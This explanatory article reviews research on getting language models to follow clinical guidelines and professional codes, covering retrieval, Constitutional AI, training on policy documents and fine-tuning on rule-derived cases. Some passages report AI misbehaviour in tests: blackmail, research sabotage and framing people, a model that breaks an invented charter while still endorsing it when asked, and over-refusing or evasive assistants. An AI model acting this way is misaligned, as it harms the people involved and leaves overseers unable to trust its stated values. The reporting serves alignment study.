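| Consistent headings, tables as lists in the text | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Instructions on how to read that structure as well | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
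| 54 example questions and answers as well | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Supplying the guideline at all accounted for 24 points of the 56-point gain, preparing it for 23 and the instructions for nine. For questions about tables, preparation accounted for 52 of the 68 points gained. The study is small, and the result for tables depends on only five questions. The researchers gave the model the whole guideline without splitting or searching it, although they describe their method as retrieval.

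They turned the tables into text because GPT-4 had correctly extracted only 16% of the relevant information from images of them. Newer models read images much better, but a person should still compare what they extract with the original. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) entered the tables and figures from four European heart guidelines by hand and checked each one against the PDF.

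### Splitting without losing the conditions

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it every few hundred words. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two refinements. Passages can overlap, so the end of one repeats at the start of the next. Or the program can search small pieces but give the model the larger passage around each match.

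Lewis and colleagues split the text at headings instead. They divided any passage over 600 tokens (words or parts of words) at a subheading or paragraph break, with a 50-token overlap, and merged passages under 200 tokens with a neighbouring passage.

A bad split can reverse an answer. NICE recommends considering a clot-dissolving drug, delivered through a thin tube, for some people with a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh. Suppose the program cuts the recommendation after its opening line:

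| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Consider the treatment for people with symptoms from a clot in these veins who have: |
| B | symptoms for less than 14 days, good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding |

A doctor asks whether to consider the treatment for a patient whose symptoms began a month ago. The search finds passage A, which shares most of its words with the question. It misses passage B, which contains the 14-day limit, because that passage mentions neither the clot nor the drug and so ranks too low. The model answers that the doctor should consider the treatment, although the patient is well past the limit. It may also cite the right recommendation number, which would make the answer look more trustworthy.

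Splitting the Missouri lawyers' rule could cause the opposite error. A model that received "shall not reveal" without the list of permitted disclosures might tell a lawyer to keep quiet about a threat to someone's life.

The safest unit is the whole recommendation, with its conditions and exceptions, whatever its length. In the clot example, an overlap of 50 tokens would have repeated the opening line at the start of passage B. But an overlap can't help when the exceptions are on another page, so those have to be copied into the passage or linked to it. A length limit can still cut off conditions or exceptions. Shen and colleagues, for example, cut each retrieved passage to 700 characters when they compared retrieval with training.

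### Labelling passages by population, date and country

Two passages can use almost the same words but apply to different people. Each passage should therefore be labelled with its guideline, section, edition, country and population, so that a search about a child can exclude advice for adults. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) describes storing legal passages with their year, citation and place in the document, and limiting the search to the relevant year. The current rules may not apply to a dispute about something that happened in 2019.

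Masimov and colleagues measured what such filters add. Their system checked answers that a model had already written by retrieving the guideline passages relevant to each claim and marking claims that contradicted them. One version stored each recommendation separately, with its strength and level of evidence. Without a filter, 46.8% of the claims it marked were real errors. Searching only the right guideline did not improve this figure (45.2%), but searching only the right section raised it to 50.6% and increased the number of known errors caught from 42 to 47 out of 59.

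This is a modest gain, and the researchers knew which section each question came from. A working system would have to infer the section or ask the user, and filtering by the wrong section would exclude the right passage.

### Searching

A keyword search looks for the words of the question and gives rare words more weight, which suits drug names. It can miss a passage that says the same thing in different words. To search by meaning, an embedding model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the question and **b** the list for a passage, both scaled to length one, their similarity is

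a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

A passage with a high similarity score is about the right subject, but the answer to the question may still be no. Lewis and colleagues give the uncut clot recommendation a similarity of 0.95 with the question about month-old symptoms, although that patient doesn't qualify. The model can only work that out if it is given the recommendation's conditions.

A program can combine the two searches by scoring each passage as the sum of w/(k + rank) over both, where w is the weight of that search and k is a constant. With equal weights of 1 and k = 60, a passage that ranks third in both searches scores 2/63 ≈ 0.0317, slightly more than one that ranks first by meaning and tenth by keywords, which scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. A slower model, called a reranker, can then read the question together with each leading passage and improve the order of those passages.

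Lewis and colleagues tested these methods with 7,901 questions on a store of 10,195 passages:

| Search | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Meaning | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Combining the searches added little, but reranking put the right passage first considerably more often. However, a language model had written each question from the passage that the search had to find. Real questions are often vaguer, and the researchers found that most poor results came from questions that weren't specific enough.

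### Handing over the passage

Lewis and colleagues gave the model the ten best passages and told it to use nothing else. They also told it to say if it found no relevant guideline, but did not test whether it would. They asked 70 questions, each answerable from a single guideline. For GPT-4.1, the share of claims supported by the source text rose from 59.6% without retrieval to 99.3% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99.1% with the prepared passages, but only 88.3% when it searched NICE's website itself.

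Seven British clinicians also marked the answers that two models gave with retrieval. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy, and on average each clinician judged one of its 70 answers unsafe. The smaller o4-mini scored 96.6%, with an average of three unsafe answers. Most of the unsafe answers had left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. A check for unsupported claims can't detect an omission, because everything in the answer is true. The clinicians did not mark any answers written without retrieval, so their scores don't show how much retrieval improved the advice.

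A developer can also stop the model from rewriting the guideline. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of each guideline and had the model return only the numbers of the relevant lines. Ordinary software then printed those lines, so the answer could not contain invented text. They tested this on 96 questions about short guidelines from a London hospital. With gpt-oss-120b, the chosen lines contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% when the model copied out sentences itself.

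Three clinicians from the research team reviewed the 96 line-number answers. They judged 60 to be just right, 28 to contain too much and 8 to have minor omissions, and they found no major omissions. Asking instead for the smallest safe set of sentences led to major omissions in 16 of 96 answers.

The line numbers may not be the only reason that method did better, because its prompt asked for as many relevant lines as possible, while the prompt for copying asked for as few as would answer the question. The study also didn't test a model writing freely, so it can't show how many false statements the method prevents in practice. Even an exact quotation can be misleading: in the clot example, a model that selected NICE's opening line but missed the 14-day limit would give the wrong advice.

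On full NICE guidelines, which averaged over 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini selected lines totalling 441 words per answer, while the reference answers averaged 28. A different method covered the medical terms better. In that method, one model call drafted an answer from memory, and another looked for guideline sentences that supported or corrected it. Line selection regained its lead in coverage when a search first narrowed each guideline to about 800 words. It therefore seems best as a final step after a search, at least for plain text, since it was not tested on tables or flowcharts.

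### Missed, distracting and misapplied passages

When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right passage, other passages may have distracted the model, or the model may have failed to apply what it read. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, ran a test that helps to separate these failures. They used BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work with an entry for each condition. Seven Gemini models wrote plans for 3,200 invented cases, and a model judge scored whether each plan followed the recommendations. On a sample of 200 plans, the judge's ratings matched physicians' ratings 89% of the time. These are the results for the weakest and strongest models:

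| What the model received | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Full entries that it selected by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Extracts from entries that it selected | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right full entry | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The right extract | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash could select up to five entries in each search. It included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment, where the condition was usually known, but in only 56.1% of cases where it had to work out what the condition might be. An assistant that receives only a list of symptoms should therefore search under several possible diagnoses or ask for more information first.

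Letting the model select more entries improved adherence up to a limit of three, but barely improved it beyond that. As the limit rose from one entry to nine, the model found the right entry more often, but that entry's average share of what it retrieved fell from 58.3% to 19.2%.

The right entry can also distract the model, because it covers many kinds of patient. One patient had a compressed nerve in the lower back and a weak foot, and needed an MRI scan immediately. The model ordered the scan in most runs when it was given only the relevant extract, but usually delayed it when given the full entry, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. But extracts sometimes left out too much. For a patient with Crohn's disease, the extract on investigations didn't include the antibiotics that the treatment section recommended.

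Even with the right extract, 3.8% of the stronger model's plans fell short, so supplying a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The result may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers built the cases and the marking criteria from the same extracts.

Developers can find where their system fails by recording the passages it retrieves. If a wrong answer becomes right when they supply the correct passage by hand, the search needs work. If it stays wrong, a better search won't help, and the clause may need clearer wording or a rule in software.

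### Revisions, national versions and copyright

Retrieval suits guidelines that change often, because a developer can replace a passage without retraining the model. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ changed the clinical advice in 140 of the 354 American entries that Bergamaschi and colleagues used. One change followed a new American guideline on high blood pressure, which lowered the threshold for recommending drugs to people with mildly raised pressure from a 10% ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke to 7.5%. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% should now start drug treatment, whereas the old edition advised only lifestyle changes.

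On 630 cases that depended on such changes, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time when given no text. A web search added 4.6 percentage points on average, and the current entry added 15. Every model did worse with the superseded entry than with no text. When a new edition comes out, the developer therefore has to remove every passage of the old one from ordinary searches and then rerun the tests.

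National differences cause similar errors. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. British guidance starts from the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and routinely offers the drug at 10% or more. A 46-year-old woman with diabetes and a 4.5% risk would get a prescription under the American rule but not the British one. On 731 pairs of cases like this, models given no guideline text scored 11.1 points lower on the international version than on the American one. Giving them the right country's entry raised the international scores by 18.9 points on average and roughly halved the gap, while the wrong country's entry lowered scores on both versions. An assistant should identify which country it is working in before it searches.

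Copyright can keep the best source out of the store. Lewis and colleagues downloaded NICE's guidelines, which anyone can read, through an official service. Bergamaschi and colleagues used BMJ's entries under licence and could not publish them or the test cases they had derived from them. Ive and colleagues could not share their hospital guidelines either. A developer who fills the store only with free documents may end up with advice from the wrong country or an old edition. It is therefore worth settling the licence before preparing the text, and checking that it allows word-for-word quotation if the system prints passages.

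## Using the code as a constitution

With retrieval, the model reads a clause before it answers. A developer can also have the model draft an answer first, then criticise and revise it using the clause, and can train the model on the revised answers. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from documents that AI companies wrote for their own models. One study used a country's penal code, but none of the training experiments below used a profession's code.

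### The steps of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with improper requests, and wrote 16 principles for criticising its answers. The table shows one of their examples beside an invented one that applies the Missouri rule on client information.

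| Step | Example from 2022 | A lawyer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Help to hack into a neighbour's wifi | A website post about a case the firm won, with the client's name and her near-bankruptcy |
| First answer | Recommends an app | Writes the post as requested |
| Critique | Hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal | The post reveals client information, and the request doesn't mention her consent |
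| Revision | Advises against it and warns of legal trouble | Describes the legal problem without details that identify her, and offers to add her name if she agrees |

In the first stage, the model revised its answer to each request four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The researchers trained a new model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them using a principle drawn at random. For the lawyer, it might choose between an anonymous post and one that names the client. The researchers recorded each choice as a proportion. If the judging model gives the anonymous post a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the anonymous post's share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They used these comparisons, along with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a preference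 model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the assistant for high-scoring answers.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels, and it almost always explained its objections instead of refusing flatly. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. In the largest models, the written critique made no noticeable difference. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated, so they would be an unreliable record of why an answer breached a firm's code. With too much training, the assistant also began using stock phrases, such as "valid, valued, and cared for" to describe users. A law firm's assistant might similarly add a warning about consent to every letter.

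The random draw is a bigger problem for a professional code. Bai and colleagues wrote broad principles, many of them similar, so nearly any of them suited nearly any harmful request. In a code of 80 distinct clauses, four random draws would include the confidentiality clause only about 5% of the time (1 − (79/80)⁴ ≈ 0.05). With other draws, the model might criticise the lawyer's post under a rule about court deadlines. He and colleagues point out that the method doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the case.

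### Criticising answers against a penal code

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) selects rules to suit the request instead of drawing them at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorts each request into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. The researchers had picked articles of the French penal code for each theme by hand. The tested model answers the request, reads the articles for its theme, explains whether the answer could lead to a violation, and revises it once.

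The confidentiality theme has a single article, 226-13, which punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their profession. It is close to the Missouri rule but lacks exceptions, which French law puts in the next article, 226-14. The researchers did not supply that article.

They tested the method on 1,000 adversarial requests, which people or programs design to get past a model's safety training. For comparison, they ran four rounds of critique and revision with the principles from 2022. GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful:

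| Model | First answer | After standard principles | After penal-code articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted more harmful answers throughout but also favoured the penal code for every model.

Models can clearly remove a lot of harmful content from their own drafts when told to look for it. Whether the articles of law helped is much less certain, because the revision prompt already requires an answer with nothing that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, even in fiction. That wording alone may counter many requests that disguise a harmful aim as a story. The standard principles also call for harmless content, but in different words, and the two methods differed in their number of rounds and their use of examples. No version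 of the test used the new prompts without the articles. Delage and colleagues leave open whether naming the theme would be enough, though they mention preliminary signs that the full articles help weaker models.

The researchers also chose some of the articles because they matched offences in collections of adversarial requests, including the one they used for the test. They left out about a fifth of the requests in that collection because these fitted none of the five themes, and the method has no articles to apply to them.

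The test had no benign requests either. The critique prompt tells the model to check whether the answer could lead to a violation "even minimally", which encourages it to find fault with legitimate work. A lawyer who has the client's written consent to the website post might get the anonymous version anyway. The judges were supposed to use a separate comparison score to mark down answers that had become useless. But in all twelve results, that score and the share of harmful answers add up to exactly 100%, so the score seems to contain no separate information about usefulness.

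A developer could test whether the full clause is useful with paired requests like those of Anichkov and colleagues. One version of the assistant would revise its answers using only the revision prompt, a second would also get the name of the relevant duty, and a third would get the prompt and the full clause. If the full clause is useful, the third version should produce fewer conflicts than the other two without spoiling more answers to the benign request in each pair.

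Delage and colleagues didn't train a model, so the loop has to run for every request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it took 44 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for the four standard rounds. It is presumably faster mostly because it runs one round instead of four. Forty-four seconds may be acceptable for a deed but would be irritating in a conversation. But because the loop needs no training, a developer can use it with a model they can't train, and can replace a clause the day the code changes.

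### General and specific principles

A profession might hope to give the model one broad duty, such as acting in the client's best interests, instead of converting its code clause by clause. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote specific principles against five model traits, including a stated desire for power and an insistence on having its own identity, and nine versions of one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used each set to train preference models and tested whether these models favoured harmless statements.

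The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on several traits. It did worst on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. A general principle would probably also do worse on duties that don't follow from ordinary morality. A model can work out from "act in the client's best interests" that it shouldn't help to deceive the client, but is much less likely to infer that every statement must list each charge separately.

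The general principle was effective only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable, so this limit may not apply to them, but another problem might. When the researchers trained an assistant on the general principle without any data on helpfulness, it became evasive and kept telling users to consult human experts. That advice would be little help to a professional, who is often the expert in question.

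The broad wording also leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the model's interpretation depends on its training data and will vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that any resulting bias is hard to detect before release. For a profession, this defeats part of the purpose of a code, which is to let members and clients look up what it requires. A general duty makes more sense as a fallback for cases the clauses don't cover.

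### Positive and negative wording

For the comparison stage, a clause has to become an instruction for choosing between two answers. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model do this in two steps. For the lawyers' rule, the first step would give "The assistant should not reveal client information without consent", and the second "Choose the response that does not reveal client information without consent". The researchers accepted 88.5% of 185 conversions without changes. Their sources were mostly one-sentence principles and survey items, so clauses with exceptions would probably need more correction.

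A small model, Llama-3-8B, then applied each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked the better answer. It picked the same answer as the people 57.8% of the time, not far above chance. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised the odds of a match by 27%. Principles about actions did slightly better than principles about character.

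This measures agreement with users' preferences, which can differ from what a code requires. The people who want a single total on their statement might well prefer the answer that breaches the code.

The researchers also trained two versions of a small model on principles from Anthropic's constitution of the time. One version used all 58 principles, and the other used 15 that a statistical method had selected for being distinct and for grouping consistently with related principles. A judge model then read each principle and chose between the trained model's answer and the original model's. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

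| Principle | Wording | Among the 15? | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aggression | Negative | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Avoid medical advice | Negative | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Be suitable for children | Positive | No | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Recognise a right to equality | Positive | Yes | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| Put humanity first | Positive | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Show ethical awareness without condescension | Negative | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
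| Average of all 58 | | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that trained models follow negatively worded principles better, although positively worded ones matched human preferences better. The evidence is mixed, since a negatively worded principle scored lowest. Many of the positively worded principles that scored badly are also abstract, so vagueness may explain their scores better than wording does.

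Whether a principle was in the constitution mattered surprisingly little. At least five of the 15 selected principles scored below 35% in both versions of the model. The version that never trained on the medical principle followed it as well as the version that did. Both versions resisted attempts to bypass their safety training better than the original model, so the training apparently made them more cautious in general without teaching them each principle. The result comes from one small model trained on conversations about harm and scored by a small judge, but it is a good reason to test every clause separately after training.

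A profession also can't choose its clauses this way, because the statistical method can drop a duty that rarely affects the sample conversations but that members still have to obey. Some of a developer's principles are also wrong for professional work. Under the medical principle, the model should avoid giving medical advice and keep to general questions about biology and medicine, but a doctor's assistant working from a clinical guideline has to do much more.

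### Training a model on the text and its reasons

In Constitutional AI, the principles determine which answers the assistant trains on, but the assistant never has to learn their text. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of OpenAI's own safety policies. A reasoning model first answers requests with the relevant policy in its prompt and refers to the policy in its reasoning. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains a model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a further stage, a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply.

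Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 puts more weight on reasons. It keeps a few absolute rules and otherwise explains the values and judgment Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to check, but argues that they can't anticipate every situation. It also worries that a model trained to follow a rule even where it makes no sense will learn unintended lessons. A model that must always recommend professional help, even to people who won't benefit, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Professions have a stronger case for rules, since clients and regulators rely on predictability. But a code's commentary often gives the reason for a clause, and the experiments at Anthropic suggest that such reasons are worth including in training.

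Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in invented scenarios that tempted it to do so:

| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No added data | 22% |
| Examples in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
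| Similar examples in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude received the relevant section of the constitution and revised the advice to fit it. This is close to the revision step of 2022, except that the model works from a section chosen for the case. The step made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone preparing training data from a code. The advice also differed greatly from the test scenarios because the user faced the dilemma, so the improvement didn't come only from practice for the test. But the examples with explanations may have been better in other ways, so the explanations might not account for the whole gain.

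The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well, without any example conversations about the test scenarios. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted after reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reported a less hopeful result from using stories alone in midtraining, which is extra training on documents before a model learns to act as an assistant. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs did no better overall on realistic tests than models trained on stories about badly behaved ones. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic's later training supported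 the same behaviour as the documents. That could explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's models but faded in OpenAI's. OpenAI also didn't try documents about a specification.

### Clauses without worked examples

Avoiding blackmail takes good character more than detailed rules, so we can learn little from Anthropic's results about a duty such as listing charges. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used something more like a professional code, an invented charter for clerks who decide which crew gets each trading run. For example, a crew must have enough skill and fewer than three runs that week, and among qualified crews the one with the fewest runs that year goes first, regardless of price.

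The researchers trained one model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of documents about this charter. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to choose by charter or by price. When the charter and price later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. It had evidently learned from the documents how to interpret the examples, as the researchers had expected from earlier work on "model spec midtraining".

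The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After that training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still discuss the charter's clauses, and it endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its rules would have missed the change.

In another experiment, the training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five fully with or without the documents. For the two clauses without examples, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. The gains were smaller when the documents only described those two clauses and gave no worked cases of them.

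Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further in a third model. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one.

The charter's rules are invented, and the researchers ran most versions only once. They also expect the leading companies to have better methods. Still, the charter experiment is the closest of these to training on a professional code, because a model can't infer the charter's rules from general decency. A developer who trains on a code should therefore write worked cases for every clause, including the minor ones.

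The 2% result also matters to a firm that trains an assistant on its own past work. If 200 of its 10,000 old client statements show a single total, they might undo much of what the model learned from the code, so the firm should find and correct them before training.

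## Fine-tuning on cases derived from guidelines

Fine-tuning a model on a long guideline takes thousands of worked cases, far more than a developer can write by hand. But if someone has already rewritten the guideline's clauses as executable rules, software can generate fictional patients and compute the right answer for each.

### From guideline text to cases

A model trained on the sentence "taper the drug in older adults" learns to continue similar sentences, but it gets no practice in recognising that a 78-year-old who wants her lorazepam renewed is one of those older adults. To provide that practice, each training example needs a patient, a question and the correct action. Shen and colleagues found that training on raw guideline text made their model less accurate than before.

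MedGuideX treats each recommendation as a function, Y = f(X), where X is a list of facts about the patient, such as age and kidney function, f is the rule, and Y is the action it prescribes. A patient's facts determine one path through the rule's conditions.

A program then made up patients for each of the 2,793 functions left after conversion. Random facts would mostly produce patients who need no action, so the program had to limit the number of such cases and cover every condition in the tree. Running the function gave the correct action, and GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation that followed the function's path through the tree. This produced 4,963 "factual" cases, in which the model gets all the facts.

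### One rule, two kinds of case

One of the functions deals with overcrowded intensive care units. In simplified form, it calls for action once a unit holds three times its usual number of patients:

```
def action_needed(patients, usual_capacity):
    return patients >= 3 * usual_capacity
```

A factual case might describe a unit that usually takes 12 patients and now has 36. That is three times its usual number, so the unit needs to act. It would not need to act with 35 patients, and the training data should include a case on each side of that threshold.

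A counterfactual case changes one fact and hides another. Suppose the model reads that a unit with 30 patients needed no action, and has to predict what would happen with 36. The question doesn't give the usual capacity, so the model has to work in three steps:

1. **Infer the hidden fact.** A capacity of 12 would explain why 30 patients called for no action, because the threshold would be 36.
2. **Make the change.** The number of patients rises to 36 and the capacity stays at 12.
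3. **Predict the action.** The unit has reached the threshold, so it needs to act.

A capacity of 13 is also consistent with the first fact. The threshold would then be 39, and no action would be needed for 36 patients. Both answers are defensible, but the stored answer depends on which capacity the program happened to draw.

Shen and colleagues found this problem when they audited their data. Of 4,623 counterfactual cases with a hidden yes-or-no fact, 1,123 allowed either value, but both values led to the same final action in all 1,123. They don't report a rate for hidden numbers. A developer could try every permitted value and drop the case if the answers differ. It may be simpler to reveal the capacity and ask about 30 and 36 patients separately, which still teaches the model the threshold.

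The researchers kept only changes that altered the function's output, which left 5,028 counterfactual cases. In 213 of them, the change affected only how many times an action appeared in the output, so nothing changed for the patient.

Errors in a rule also spread to its cases. The function for children's urine samples failed to give an exception priority over the general rule. It produced six counterfactual cases, and correcting it changes an answer in four of them. Rerunning the faulty function reproduces every stored answer, so only a comparison with the guideline can reveal the error.

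### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the explanations and answers for an equal mix of factual and counterfactual cases. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the factual cases alone. The model wrote 24 answers to each question, and each answer o earned a reward:

r(o) = −1 if the format is wrong; 1 if the format is right and the action equals f(X); 0 otherwise

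Training then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all 24 answers get the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from the question. The formula also doesn't score the explanation, so a correct action chosen for a bad reason gets the full reward.

To find out whether running the rules was worth the trouble, Shen and colleagues made a second set of answers for the same patients. This time GPT-5.4 read the guideline text and wrote the answer itself. They trained the same nine-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on diagnoses from published case reports and on American medical licensing questions. The figures are gains over the untrained model, in percentage points:

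| Training | Case reports, model-written answers | Case reports, executed rules | Exam, model-written answers | Exam, executed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, mixed cases | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only, factual cases | 4.7 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Both stages | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 6.9 |

The researchers tried 15 combinations of data and stages, and the executed rules did better in all of them on both tests. The result is consistent, but the 15 combinations share a base model and a set of patients, so they are far from independent. Model-written answers still delivered about 75% of the full gain on the case reports and 81% on the exam, which makes them useful when a clause can't be written as a function. The training improved diagnosis and exam performance, but neither test measures adherence to a guideline.

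Counterfactual cases helped most when the researchers mixed them with factual ones in the first stage. Training on one kind and then the other left the model worse at the case reports than it had been at the start. The gains fell to 6.0 and 5.6 points when the same mixed first stage was followed by reinforcement learning on counterfactual cases.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Since the reward ignored the explanation, Shen and colleagues also tried adding a score for it. A model judge looked up the most relevant recommendation and decided whether the explanation was consistent with it. Accuracy fell on all four medical tests, from an average of 58.85% with the simpler reward to 56.15%, which was still above the untrained model's 53.29%. One possible reason for the drop is that an answer could now earn credit for sounding like the guideline even if it recommended the wrong action.

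*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) reported the opposite result. The study used the American College of Radiology's criteria for when a scan is appropriate, which come with written justifications from the expert panels. It covered 30 conditions and about 1,800 combinations of patient and procedure, each labelled "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate".

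One of their rewards compares each sentence of the experts' reasoning with the most similar sentence in the model's answer. If the best matches for three expert sentences score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is their average, 0.7, or zero if the model chose the wrong label. In another version, a small judge model scores the reasoning, and the model being trained earns that score separately from its reward for the right label.

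The scores below are F1, averaged over the three labels:

| Model | The 30 training conditions | Four new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, rewarded for label and format | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| The same, with research abstracts in the prompt | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| With abstracts and a judge's score for reasoning | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| With abstracts and the similarity reward | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| 8B, trained to imitate the labels | 36.7% | 43.3% |
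| Llama 405B, not trained on the task | 47.0% | 51.7% |

Supplying the evidence added 12 points on familiar conditions, and rewarding the reasoning added another 6 or 7. On the new conditions, the large untrained model did best. Four conditions are too few for firm conclusions, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained on some guidelines will beat a bigger model on different ones.

It isn't clear why the extra reward helped here and hurt MedGuideX. Withholding it from wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because the judge's separate score worked equally well. The radiology rewards compared the model's reasoning with an expert's reasoning about the same question, which is a more precise target than general consistency with a recommendation. The radiology model also started out much weaker, so it had more room to improve.

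A third study suggests that a model can learn to follow a guideline's steps too rigidly. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on cancer guidelines and scored both its answers and its adherence to the guideline:

| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
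| Imitate answers and one guideline path per case | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| Reward several paths, only when the answer is right | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Imitating a path improved adherence by 18 points but reduced accuracy by 14 points. Bhatt and Zitnik give two reasons for the drop in accuracy. Several valid paths can lead to the same treatment, and training on one of them penalises the others. A path can also end in a step that doesn't answer the question, such as ordering a test when the doctor asked about treatment. Their method generates several plausible paths and rewards the model for resembling them, but only if its final answer is correct. It measures resemblance by shared words, so it can fail to recognise the same step described in different words.

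### Changing one finding in an unseen guideline

Shen and colleagues tested MedGuideX on guideline documents that they had kept out of training, because memorising the training cases would help little with a new guideline. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases from these documents and made two edits to each, one to a finding that should not affect the action and one to a finding that should.

Under the benzodiazepine guideline, for example, changing the lorazepam patient's age from 78 to 80 should not change the advice, but changing ten years of daily use to ten days should. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both the original and the edited case correctly.

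| Model | Correct actions, all 300 cases | Correct pairs when the action should stay | Correct pairs when the action should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.7% | 47 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Trained on model-written answers | 64.3% | 52 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| MedGuideX | 68.3% | 59 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

MedGuideX improved most at changing the action when it should change, which is what the counterfactual cases were meant to teach. It also got better at keeping the action the same when it should, although its counterfactual training contained only changes that altered the function's output. It still failed on almost half of the pairs where one finding should have changed its advice.

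All three models received the guideline passage, so the test measures how well they apply a rule given to them. It doesn't show that MedGuideX has memorized guidelines, or that it could apply a new one without the text. GPT-6.1 Sol generated the reference answers, and the researchers used them directly for scoring, so some answers marked as errors may be correct where the reference is wrong. The sample is also small. If the two trained models' errors were independent, the ten-point difference between 51 and 41 would have a standard error of about seven points.

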